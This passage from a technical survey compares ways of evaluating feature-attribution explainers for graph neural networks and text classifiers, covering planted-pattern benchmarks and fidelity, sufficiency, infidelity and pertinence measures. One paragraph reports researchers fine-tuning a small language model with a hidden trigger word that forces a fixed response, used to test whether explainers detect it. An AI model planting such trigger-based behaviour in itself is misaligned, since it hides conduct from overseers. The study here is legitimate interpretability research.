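Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid redundant patterns, weak models and trivial answers. But a GNN could still detect second houses and predict "one" otherwise. Four of the eleven node features in the standard version also correlate with the label, so the GNN could get some of its accuracy from them instead of from counting houses. A better generator makes it more likely that an accurate model uses the pattern, but researchers still have to check whether the trained model does.

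### Molecules with a checked rule

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, carried out such a check on real molecules. They labelled 50,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database using rules that a program can apply to their structure. The seven tasks include detecting a boron atom, detecting a halogen, detecting an indole (a particular pair of fused rings) and deciding whether a molecule has more than four rings. Computed labels avoid the disputes over what makes a MUTAG molecule mutagenic.

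To check what the GNN relied on, the researchers replaced the atoms in the reference answer with carbon and measured its F1 score again. This score, out of 100, combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positives found. It fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron, from nearly 100 to 0.2 for halogens and from 99.3 to 8.6 for indoles. For PAINS, a set of 480 structures that cause false alarms in drug screening, it fell only from 94 to 40. The GNN may have partly used something else in that task, so a poor explanation score there is harder to interpret. The check did not cover the two ring tasks.

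The substitution shows that the GNN needed the boron atom, but not that the atom was enough. Proszewska and colleagues therefore also tested the GNN on molecules made of randomly combined atoms, many of them chemically impossible. The GNN still detected boron almost perfectly, even though any patterns that usually accompany boron were no longer a reliable guide. The two tests are strong evidence that the GNN uses the boron atom, though Proszewska and colleagues say they can't fully guarantee that it uses nothing else.

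Explanations were scored separately for molecules with and without the pattern. When the pattern was present, the score was the AUROC. When it was absent, all atoms were assumed to be equally important, and an explanation passed if no atom's score was an outlier. The table gives averages across tasks for some of the explainers. PGMExplainer fits a statistical model of how the prediction depends on the nodes.

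| Explainer | Pattern present (AUROC) | Pattern absent (share passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Gradient | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The gradient-based methods were better at finding a pattern, but they often picked out atoms in molecules without one. A grader who saw only molecules with the pattern would not notice this. Scoring only the GNN's correct predictions barely changed most results, so its mistakes don't explain the low scores.

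The scores for molecules without the pattern are less conclusive. A GNN that finds no boron may still respond more strongly to changes in some atoms than in others, as Proszewska and colleagues note when explaining why the gradient methods fail. A gradient that reflects this uneven response accurately describes the GNN, even though no atom is relevant to the rule. The low score shows that the map would mislead a chemist who wants to know which atoms caused the label, but it doesn't show that the explainer calculated the map wrongly.

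### Planted shortcuts in images and text

Researchers can plant a feature in real images or text and arrange the labels so that a model must use that feature to predict them accurately. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reassign labels to weaken their link with the original content, then add a feature that predicts the new labels. If nothing else predicts the labels well, high accuracy shows that the model uses the planted feature.

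*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a direct check for text by Bastings and colleagues (2022). They insert words that act as shortcuts, verify that the trained model uses them, and then see whether explainers rank those words near the top. In the film reviews, one could add the word "lamp" to many negative reviews and train a classifier. If adding "lamp" to favourable reviews then makes the classifier label them negative, it has learned the shortcut. An explainer that ignores "lamp" in those reviews has missed a word that changed the prediction.

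Lee and colleagues' results show how much this check matters. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They also trained a second version that responded to the trigger more reliably but performed worse on other tasks. They then measured what share of the attribution each explainer assigned to the trigger word. Feature ablation, which removes tokens and records how the output changes, assigned it 8 per cent in the first version and 100 per cent in the second. A sampling method based on Shapley values, which average a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens, assigned it 6 per cent in the first and 67 per cent in the second.

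Someone who saw only the first version's results might have concluded that both explainers were nearly useless. Integrated gradients did badly on both versions, giving the trigger about −1 and 4 per cent of the attribution. Its poor result on the more reliable version is better evidence against it, at least with the settings Lee and colleagues used.

### Models built by hand

Lee and colleagues went further by setting the weights of some small networks by hand. One network returns a weighted sum of its inputs, and another has inputs that cancel each other out. Because these networks are not trained, the rule each one follows is known for certain.

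This approach uncovered a bug. One of the networks had inputs that added the same amount to the score of every class, so they could not affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT, an explainer that compares an input with a baseline, should have given these inputs no importance, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Integrated gradients had an error of 0. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a misplaced normalisation step, and correcting it reduced DeepLIFT's error to 0. The faulty version had an error of only 0.002 on the trained network they used for comparison, so the bug would have been easy to miss there.

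Even when the rule is known, more than one attribution can be correct. For example, suppose a program returns "negative" only if "nothing" and "fresh" both occur. Removing either word changes the answer, so each could get full credit. Shapley values would instead give each word half. Both attributions correctly describe the program, but the first measures the effect of removing each word, while the second divides the total effect between them.

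Lee and colleagues derived their reference scores by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise defines importance by intervening on the model. Both definitions are reasonable, but they favour explainers that use a similar one. A disagreement with the reference is clear evidence of an error only if the explainer is meant to measure the same thing, or if it assigns importance to an input that can't affect the output.

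### From the benchmark to another model

The last step of the chain assumes that an explainer that works on the benchmark will work elsewhere. Lee and colleagues found that explainers' errors differed even between networks they built and networks they trained for the same task. With inputs that cancel each other out, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the built network and 0.060 on the trained one. The Shapley method, with errors of 0.055 and 0.068, was clearly better on the built network but only about as good on the trained one.

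Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the cancellation in the built network reduces some gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the calculation over many neurons. An explainer can therefore fail on one network and do well on another that gives nearly the same answers.

Results on real data vary too. Chaszczewicz reports that SubgraphX did best on Agarwal and colleagues' synthetic graphs, but gradient-based methods did best on their three real-world data sets. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 explainers on eight GNN designs and six data sets. According to Chaszczewicz's summary of that study, the best explainer varied by data set, and some explainers worked well for certain GNN designs but failed for others.

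Higgins and colleagues' cancer study shows why the last step is hard to test directly. GNNExplainer always ranked a correct gene first in the artificial networks with a planted hub (a well-connected gene that influences its neighbours). The researchers then trained a GNN to detect breast cancer from real gene activity and measured how strongly the explanations concentrated around four known cancer genes. GNNExplainer scored below 0.3 for all four, while integrated gradients scored between 4.4 and 11.2.

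The result on real data doesn't show that GNNExplainer stopped working, because the real GNN may have relied on other genes, in which case the expected answer was wrong. The four genes are what a cancer biologist would look for, so the comparison measures plausibility, as ERASER does. To find out whether GNNExplainer failed, Higgins and colleagues would have to establish what the GNN relied on, and they can't do that with the planted networks.

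A benchmark can expose a bad explainer if researchers have verified what the benchmark's model relies on. A failure is a reason to distrust the explainer on models that work in a similar way, and a success is a reason to try it. But an explainer with a perfect score for identifying one classifier's reliance on "lamp" could still be wrong when it highlights "nothing fresh" for another. To check that highlight, a developer has to test the classifier that made the prediction.

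## Measuring faithfulness by removing or keeping the highlighted part

A developer can test whether the phrase "nothing fresh" was necessary for a classifier's "negative" prediction by deleting the phrase, running the classifier again and checking whether the probability of "negative" falls. To test whether the phrase is sufficient, the developer can delete everything else and check whether the probability stays high. Neither test needs a ground truth, because both compare the classifier's output on the original text with its output on the edited text.

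### The same two questions for graphs and text

For graphs, Yuan and colleagues give the usual formulas. Let $y_i$ be the class the GNN predicts for graph $G_i$, and $f(G_i)_{y_i}$ its probability for that class. The explanation is a mask $m_i$, with a 1 for every part the explainer marks and a 0 for every other part. $G_i^{m_i}$ is the graph with only the marked parts, and $G_i^{1-m_i}$ is the graph without them. Over $N$ graphs,

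$$\text{Fidelity+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\right)$$

$$\text{Fidelity−} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\right)$$

Fidelity+ measures how necessary the marked parts are to the GNN's prediction, so higher is better. Fidelity− measures how much confidence the GNN loses when its input contains only the marked parts, so lower is better. A coarser version replaces each probability with 1 if the GNN still predicts $y_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Fidelity+ then becomes the share of predictions that change, so a fall in probability from 0.92 to 0.55 in a two-class task doesn't affect the score, because the predicted class stays the same.

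For text, the standard formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*. If $x$ is the text, $r$ the rationale, $x \setminus r$ the text with the rationale deleted and $j$ the predicted class, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_j - f(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x)_j - f(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the same as Fidelity+, and sufficiency is the same as Fidelity−, apart from the averaging. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) applies the text formulas directly to a model of hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes.

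The names of these metrics are confusing, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check the formulas. A low sufficiency score means that the rationale is sufficient, so "sufficiency gap" is a clearer name. Papers also use the plus and minus signs in Fidelity+ and Fidelity− inconsistently. *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026) uses Fidelity+ for sufficiency and Fidelity− for necessity, and higher is better for both. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes Fidelity+ as the change caused by removing the important parts and then, a line later, as how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction.

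In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "The acting is superb and the story moves quickly" a 0.92 probability of being positive. Without "superb" the probability is 0.35, and with "superb" alone it is 0.88. If the explainer marks only "superb", the word's necessity is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, so most of the classifier's confidence depends on it. The sufficiency gap is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, so the word by itself restores nearly all of that confidence.

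Both scores depend on how the developer removes parts of the input. A developer can delete a word or replace it with a blank. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* replaces node features with their average values from the training data. Any of these methods can produce an out-of-distribution input, which may change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

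### When either of two words is enough

Suppose a different classifier gives a probability of 0.95 to any review that contains "superb" or "moving", and 0.05 to all others. The review is "A superb, moving film about two brothers at sea."

| Marked words | Probability without them | Probability with them alone | Necessity | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
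| "superb", "moving" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "film" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 |

Marking "superb" gives perfect sufficiency and zero necessity, because "moving" remains when "superb" is removed. The single edge of the triangle scored zero for the same reason. A developer who measured only necessity could not distinguish "superb", which the classifier responds to, from "film", which it ignores.

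The opposite happens with a classifier that needs two words together, such as the program that returns "negative" only if "nothing" and "fresh" both occur. Marking "fresh" alone gives high necessity and poor sufficiency.

Some researchers merge the two scores. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the characterization score, a harmonic mean like the one in Azzolin and colleagues' faithfulness measure:

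$$\frac{2 \times \text{Fidelity+} \times (1 - \text{Fidelity−})}{\text{Fidelity+} + (1 - \text{Fidelity−})}$$

The explanation with a necessity of 0.57 and a gap of 0.04 scores 0.72. In the either-word example, "superb" and "film" both score 0, so the merged score does not distinguish half of a correct answer from a wrong one. Reporting the two scores separately is safer.

Real explainers show the same split. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* counts how often removing an explanation changes the predicted label (necessity) and how often the explanation alone preserves it (sufficiency). The test used the MUTAG molecules whose label matches the presence or absence of a nitro group on a benzene ring. CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for a small deletion that changes the prediction, scored 96 per cent on necessity and 7 per cent on sufficiency. GNNExplainer, which looks for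 a subgraph that preserves the prediction, scored 72 and 97 per cent. The paper's own explainer, CF², optimises for both and scored 97 and 100 per cent. Each method did well on what it optimises, so these results are little help in deciding which one to trust for other purposes.

The paper also offers some evidence that the two scores agree with a known answer where there is one. On this data set and two synthetic ones, the harmonic mean of the scores ranked four explainers in the same order as the overlap between their explanations and the expected pattern. This is encouraging, because a random ranking of four would match only one time in 24 on a single data set. But the GNNs were about 98 per cent accurate on simple patterns, and CF², which came first in every ranking, was designed with the two scores in mind.

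### Why explanations must be the same size

An explainer that highlights the whole input always gets perfect sufficiency, because keeping the marked part changes nothing and the gap is 0 for every model and every input. Its necessity can look good too. If the classifier gives an empty text a probability of 0.50, highlighting all of "The acting is superb and the story moves quickly." has a necessity of 0.42, even though the highlight gives the developer no information.

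Researchers therefore report sparsity, the share of the input left unmarked:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\right)$$

Here $|m_i|$ is the number of parts the explainer marks in graph $i$, and $|M_i|$ is the total number of parts. Marking all nine words of the review gives a sparsity of 0, and marking only "superb" gives 0.89.

Reporting sparsity beside the other scores isn't enough, because a larger highlight has an advantage that nobody knows how to correct for. In the MUTAG comparison, GNNExplainer marked 15 edges per molecule and CF-GNNExplainer marked about eight, out of roughly 33. Size alone could explain some of the difference between their sufficiency scores of 97 and 7 per cent. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explainers at the same sparsity, for example by having each mark a fixed percentage of the input. Recent papers such as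 *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) do this at several sparsity levels. However, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that fidelity measures can favour redundant explanations.

DeYoung and colleagues set the size of the highlighted part in two ways. The first is to mark as many words as people marked on average in the same data set. This is convenient, but the classifier may use far more or far fewer words than people do. The second is to take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results, which avoids relying on a single cut-off.

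### Checking the numbers in an attribution

Necessity and sufficiency use an attribution only to decide which parts to mark. If an explainer doubled all its scores, the same words would come out on top and neither result would change. Infidelity, a measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, tests the numbers themselves. It treats an attribution as a forecast of how the output will respond to changes in the input:

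$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi(f,x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the input as a list of numbers, $f$ is the model's output, $\Phi(f,x)$ is the attribution and $I$ is a change subtracted from the input. The term $I^{T}\Phi(f,x)$ multiplies the change in each part of the input by that part's attribution score and sums the results to give the predicted drop in the output. The actual drop is $f(x) - f(x-I)$. The measure averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual drops over many changes, so lower is better.

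In the either-word example, let 1 mean that a word is present and 0 that it is absent. The forecast drop is then the sum of the deleted words' scores. Suppose the test deletes "superb" alone, "moving" alone, or both together, equally often. The actual drops are 0, 0 and 0.90, respectively.

| Score for "superb" | Score for "moving" | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
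| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Giving all the credit to one word is no better than giving no credit at all. The best possible scores are 0.30 for each word, but they still leave an infidelity of 0.09 because no sum of separate contributions can represent the fact that either word is enough on its own. This error comes from the format of the explanation, so a better explainer couldn't reduce it.

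The result also depends heavily on which changes the test makes. If it only deletes both words together, any two scores that add up to 0.90 are perfect, including 0.90 and 0. Integrated gradients always produces scores that add up to the total drop between the input and its baseline, so it always does perfectly on such a test. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is the best attribution for tiny changes to one part at a time, and that Shapley values are best for another choice of changes. The choice of changes may therefore decide which method scores best, so it needs a reason. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues argue for removing whole squares, since the neighbours of a single missing pixel still carry most of its information.

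Researchers now use these measures together on large language models, as in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). However, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

### The random baseline

A Fidelity+ score should be compared with the score from highlighting random parts of the input at the same sparsity. A score of 0.49 means that removing the highlighted part lowers the GNN's confidence by about half of its full range, but some models' confidence drops that much whichever part is removed.

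Yuan and colleagues measured faithfulness this way for seven explainers on six data sets. The table gives some of their historical results at a sparsity of 0.7, meaning that each explainer marks 30 per cent of the input.

| Explainer | Graph-SST2, Fidelity+ | Graph-SST2, Fidelity− | BA-2Motifs, Fidelity+ | BA-2Motifs, Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.092 | 0.275 | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.095 | 0.199 | 0.497 | 0.534 |
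| PGExplainer | 0.189 | 0.085 | 0.113 | 0.023 |
| SubgraphX | 0.315 | −0.029 | 0.864 | 0.069 |

GNNExplainer scores 0.497 on BA-2Motifs, almost exactly the score for random highlighting. SubgraphX scores only 0.315 on the film reviews, but that is more than three times the random score there. SubgraphX's negative Fidelity− means the GNN was on average slightly more confident when given only the marked words than when given the whole review.

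GNNExplainer recovered planted edges well on BA-Shapes, the graph with attached houses, with an AUROC of 0.88. On the Graph-SST2 reviews, however, its Fidelity+ was 0.095, against 0.092 for random highlighting. These are different measures on different GNNs, so the AUROC and Fidelity+ scores can't be compared directly. But GNNExplainer also beat the random baseline on Fidelity+ for BA-Shapes (0.29 against 0.19), so the change of measure doesn't explain its poor result on reviews. Someone who chose GNNExplainer for its results on BA-Shapes would have got highlights whose removal affected the sentiment classifier about as much as removing random parts.

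Its highlights still had some value, though, since keeping only the parts it marked lowered the GNN's confidence by 0.199, compared with 0.275 for random parts. PGExplainer's results on BA-2Motifs differ more between the two tests. Its highlights were nearly sufficient, but removing them had far less effect than removing random edges, much as removing "superb" has little effect when "moving" remains.

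Explainers generally beat the random baseline, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the Fidelity scores are correct. This result shows only that the scores can distinguish most explainers from guesswork. A useful measure has to do that, but an explainer can beat guesswork and still be wrong about much of what the model used.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues compared explainers with random scores, averaged over ten runs for each data set. On film reviews, the explainer LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency gap of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. Attention weights did slightly worse than LIME on both tests, with 0.129 and 0.097. But they agreed much better with the words people had marked, so a grader would probably have preferred them. On this measure, where 1 is perfect,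 attention weights scored 0.417, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259.

The contrast is starker for a data set of clinical trial reports, where the task is to say whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly affect an outcome. Attention weights scored 0.506 for agreement with people, against 0.014 for random scores, but the two had almost the same comprehensiveness (−0.002 and −0.001). However, the classifier was poor, with an F1 of 0.43, and even the best explainer reached a comprehensiveness of only 0.046, so deleting words hardly changed the output and the test had little to detect.

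A fair baseline has to match the explanation's size. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares pairs of phrases with random selections that contain the same average number of words or word fragments. Counting how often an explainer beats the baseline also helps, because an average can hide many failures. For a language model that generates text, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that an attribution's ranking beat random orderings for 91 per cent of tested outputs when words were deleted, and for 78 per cent when words were added back.

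### Eight explainers against random orderings

Nerini and colleagues' July 2026 benchmark of about two million explanations includes the random baseline in its score. They used five data sets, each for predictions about nodes and about links between nodes, for a total of ten tasks. Some tasks involve predicting a class and others a number. For each task, they explained 100 predictions by two-layer GNNs of two designs.

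Their measure of faithfulness is called pertinence. For edges, it works as follows:

1. Remove edges one at a time, starting with the one the explainer scores highest, and record the GNN's output after each removal.
2. Stop when the prediction changes, or after 100 removals. Call the number of removals $K$.
3. Remove $K$ edges in a random order and record the outputs again.
4. Count the share of steps at which the explainer's order had pushed the output strictly lower.

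In symbols, with $C_{del}(k)$ and $C_{rand}(k)$ for the outputs after $k$ removals in the two orders,

$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[C_{del}(k) < C_{rand}(k)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nerini and colleagues average $p$ over 30 to 100 random orders. For node features, they replace values with those of a typical example that has a different prediction. A score near 1 means that the explainer's order almost always does more damage, and they treat 0.5 as the level of random guessing. Pertinence is thus a test of necessity, and it includes no test of what happens when only the important parts remain.

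The table gives average pertinence for the classification tasks. Saliency is the plain gradient, and deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation. GraphMask learns which edges a GNN does not need.

| Explainer | Nodes: features | Nodes: edges | Links: features | Links: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Gradient × input | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
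| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

No explainer was best in every column, but integrated gradients and gradient × input were always best or close to it. Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient × input as the default because it took at most about 0.03 seconds per explanation, while integrated gradients took around a second on most tasks. GNNExplainer ranked features well but ranked edges barely better than chance, even though it is best known for its explanatory subgraphs.

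Nerini and colleagues attribute the success of gradient methods to their access to the GNN's internal calculations. A simpler reason may be that multiplying the gradient by an input's value roughly estimates how much the output would change if that value were set to zero. For edges, this is close to what the test measures. The ranking is therefore good evidence about which explainer best predicts the effect of removing parts of the input, but weaker evidence about faithfulness in any wider sense.

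A random order is also easy to beat. As with the planted houses, ranking the nearest edges first would probably do better without using anything the GNN had learned. Guided backpropagation scores 0.84 on edges here, although it failed the randomisation tests on ordinary images, and we can't tell from a comparison with random orders how much of that score depends on training.

Scores below 0.5 also need careful interpretation, because ties count as failures. For the nine-word review and the classifier that needs only "superb" or "moving", a perfect explainer ranks those two words first. Under the same procedure, deleting the first of them leaves the output at 0.95, the same as deleting any other word, so that step is a tie. Deleting both changes the prediction, and a random order would achieve this in two deletions only one time in 36. The perfect explainer's expected pertinence is therefore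 about 0.49. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties can depress the score, particularly on tasks with few features, yet in their guidelines they advise rejecting anything under 0.5 and set 0.6 as the minimum for use.

They also measured stability, meaning whether an explainer returns the same explanation when run twice on the same input. Six of the eight scored a perfect 1.00 because they involve no randomness. A perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since an explainer that always marked the first three edges in the file would also get one.

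The benchmark leaves out some strong candidates, including SubgraphX and PGExplainer, because Nerini and colleagues required every explainer to handle all the task types, score both features and edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. SubgraphX had the best Fidelity+ of any method on five of the six data sets in the older survey, so ranking first among these eight doesn't make gradient × input the best explainer available. Nerini and colleagues advise developers to measure pertinence again on their own data, with 50 to 100 predictions at first and at least 200 before deployment. The researchers' software is proprietary, so most developers would have to write the test themselves from the published pseudocode.

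## When faithfulness scores are themselves misleading

A developer can calculate a faithfulness score correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Deleting "nothing fresh" from the example review leaves "The cast is likeable but the script has." If the classifier then becomes less confident that the review is negative, the score is the same whether the classifier relied on the phrase or just handles broken sentences badly.

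### Inputs unlike the training data

The shortened review is an out-of-distribution input, and graphs have the same problem. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) took a GNN trained on MUTAG and gave it only the explanatory subgraphs of toxic molecules. The GNN's representations of these subgraphs were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified the subgraphs as non-toxic. Fidelity− would therefore penalise the explainer, even though the subgraphs were valid toxic fragments.

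In Amara and colleagues' BA-HouseGrid data, each graph contains either a house or a grid, which determines the label. Edges outside the house or grid shouldn't matter, but the GNN's accuracy fell even when the researchers removed those edges first. Some of the drop in an ordinary removal test can therefore come from the removal itself.

One repair is to train the model on altered inputs so that they are no longer strange to it. Hooker and colleagues introduced this idea for image classifiers in 2018 with a procedure called ROAR. It removes the features that an explainer scores highest from the images, retrains the classifier on what is left, and measures how far its accuracy falls. GInX-Eval adapts the procedure to graphs. Amara and colleagues delete the top 10 per cent of edges from every training and test graph, train the existing GNN a little further on the reduced graphs, and measure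 its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. They repeat this for 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on. The score after removing a fraction $t$ is

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{TestAcc}(t)$$

so a high score means that the GNN could no longer do the task. On BA-HouseGrid, this extra training worked as intended. Removing the irrelevant edges first no longer hurt accuracy, while removing the house or grid first caused a sharp drop.

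But retraining changes what the test measures. Fidelity+ measures whether this model relied on the marked parts, whereas the GInX score measures whether a retrained model can manage without them. Suppose that favourable reviews usually contain both "superb" and "moving", and that a classifier uses only "superb", so an explainer that marks "superb" is right. If a developer deletes "superb" from every review and retrains the classifier, the classifier can learn to use "moving" instead. Its accuracy then hardly falls, and the correct explanation gets a bad score. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can hide an effect until all of them are gone. The score also covers a whole data set, so a developer can't use it to check the highlight on one review.

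Retraining can also let the model learn from the removal. When Amara and colleagues set the weights of the marked edges to zero instead of deleting the edges, accuracy fell only about a tenth as much. They suspect the GNN could still use the masked edges.

Their results conflict with those of other tests. Integrated gradients, GradCAM and several other explainers did no better than random highlighting, while GNNExplainer was among the best. Nerini and colleagues' ranking for edges was nearly the opposite, though they studied predictions about nodes and links instead of whole graphs. On every data set but one in the GInX test, removing random edges hurt accuracy about as much as removing the expected answer, so the results are hard to interpret and GNNExplainer's high score is weak evidence in its favour.

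Another fix leaves the model unchanged and makes the altered graphs less unusual. Robust Fidelity, from Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, deletes a random subset of the marked edges to test necessity, or of the unmarked edges to test sufficiency. It repeats this many times and averages the change in the output, as Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. If each edge has a low chance of being deleted, most of the explanation survives and the graph still looks fairly normal.

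This also means that the test measures the effect of slightly damaging the explanation rather than removing it. In the earlier classifier, either "superb" or "moving" is enough. An explainer correctly marks both words, and deleting both lowers the probability by 0.90. If a random test deletes each marked word with a probability of 0.1, both disappear in only 1 per cent of trials, so the average drop is 0.009 and a complete and correct explanation looks almost unnecessary.

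F-Fidelity is a later measure from some of the same researchers. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) groups it with Robust Fidelity, as measures that randomise the evaluation or fine-tune the model for it. If a measure relies on fine-tuning, its score describes the fine-tuned model, which may reach its predictions differently from the original.

When a self-explaining GNN is run on its own explanatory subgraph, it selects an explanation again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reports that the new selection can differ from the old one. The GNN scores each edge using messages from the surrounding graph, and these messages change once the GNN has weakened or dropped other edges. On BA-2Motifs, the scores of edges in the house or ring stayed fairly stable, while those of some other edges changed a lot. The paper's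 remedy is to run the model twice and reduce the scores that changed. That may produce a cleaner picture, but the prediction did not necessarily depend on the edges with stable scores.

### Two ways to remove an edge

Suppose a node in a GNN averages the messages from its three neighbours, so each message has a weight of 1/3. If a researcher deletes two of the edges from the graph, the remaining message has a weight of 1. If the researcher instead keeps those edges but sets their messages to zero, the remaining message still has a weight of 1/3.

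When a node averages messages of 3, 6 and 9, the result is 6. There are two reasonable ways to "remove" the first two edges. Deleting them raises the average to 9, while setting their messages to zero lowers it to 3.

Di Mauro and colleagues show where the difference comes from. If a node $v$ adds up weighted messages, then in the first layer the gap between deleting and silencing a set of edges $U$ is

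$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \left[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\right]\psi_{uv}$$

where $E$ is the full set of edges, $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$, and $c_{uv}$ is its weight given the edges present. The sum covers only the edges that remain. In the example, the gap is (1 − 1/3) × 9 = 6, the difference between 9 and 3. The removed edges contribute nothing to it.

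Some GNNs, such as GIN, avoid the problem. GIN adds up messages with a fixed weight of 1, so deleting an edge gives the same result as silencing it. In GCN and GATv2, deleting an edge changes the weights of other edges, because GCN sets its weights by how many neighbours each node has and GATv2's attention weights must add up to 1.

An explainer also alters edges while computing its scores, so the choice of how to alter them arises in both explanation and evaluation. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether the two choices interact. They built two versions of integrated gradients, one that weakens edges before the GNN computes its weights, as deletion would, and another that weakens only the messages. They scored each version's edge ranking using both methods of removal, removing the top 10 to 50 per cent of edges and measuring the area under the curve of the drop in output. A larger area means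 that removing the top-ranked edges lowered the output more.

If $F_{SM}$ is the area for the ranking built by structural deletion and tested by silencing messages, and the other letters work the same way, then

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

$C_S$ is the advantage of the deletion-based ranking when the test deletes edges, and $C_M$ is the advantage of the message-based ranking when the test silences messages. If the choice of test didn't affect the comparison between the rankings, $D$ would be zero.

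They ran this on nine data sets, training ten models at each of four depths for every combination of data set and design. GIN was the control, and its two tests agreed to within 0.00001 on the score for the predicted class. Of the GCN and GATv2 combinations, 11 had models good enough to analyse. $D$ was positive in 10 of the 11, and in nine of those 10 each ranking did better on the test that matched how it was built. The table shows four of the 11.

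| Data set and GNN | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (4,337 molecules), GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| Mutagenicity (4,337 molecules), GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

On the 4,337 molecules, one explainer did better when tested by deletion and the other did better when tested by silencing. Synth-Dist, an artificial task about the distance between two houses, is the exception among the 10 positive results, because the message-based ranking won both tests. On BA-2Motifs, $D$ was not clearly different from zero, and its sign changed with the number of layers.

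The effect is less consistent for GNNExplainer. Di Mauro and colleagues built it in both ways too, and each version did better on its own test in only four of the 11 combinations. They treat this part as exploratory because repeated runs of GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave different results. But when they kept a GNNExplainer ranking fixed and changed only the test, its score changed detectably in seven of the 11 combinations.

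An undirected edge carries messages in both directions, and a researcher can remove one direction at a time or both together. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both, $D$ became positive on BA-2Motifs and in all 11 combinations. The results also depended somewhat on whether they measured the class probability or the raw score behind it.

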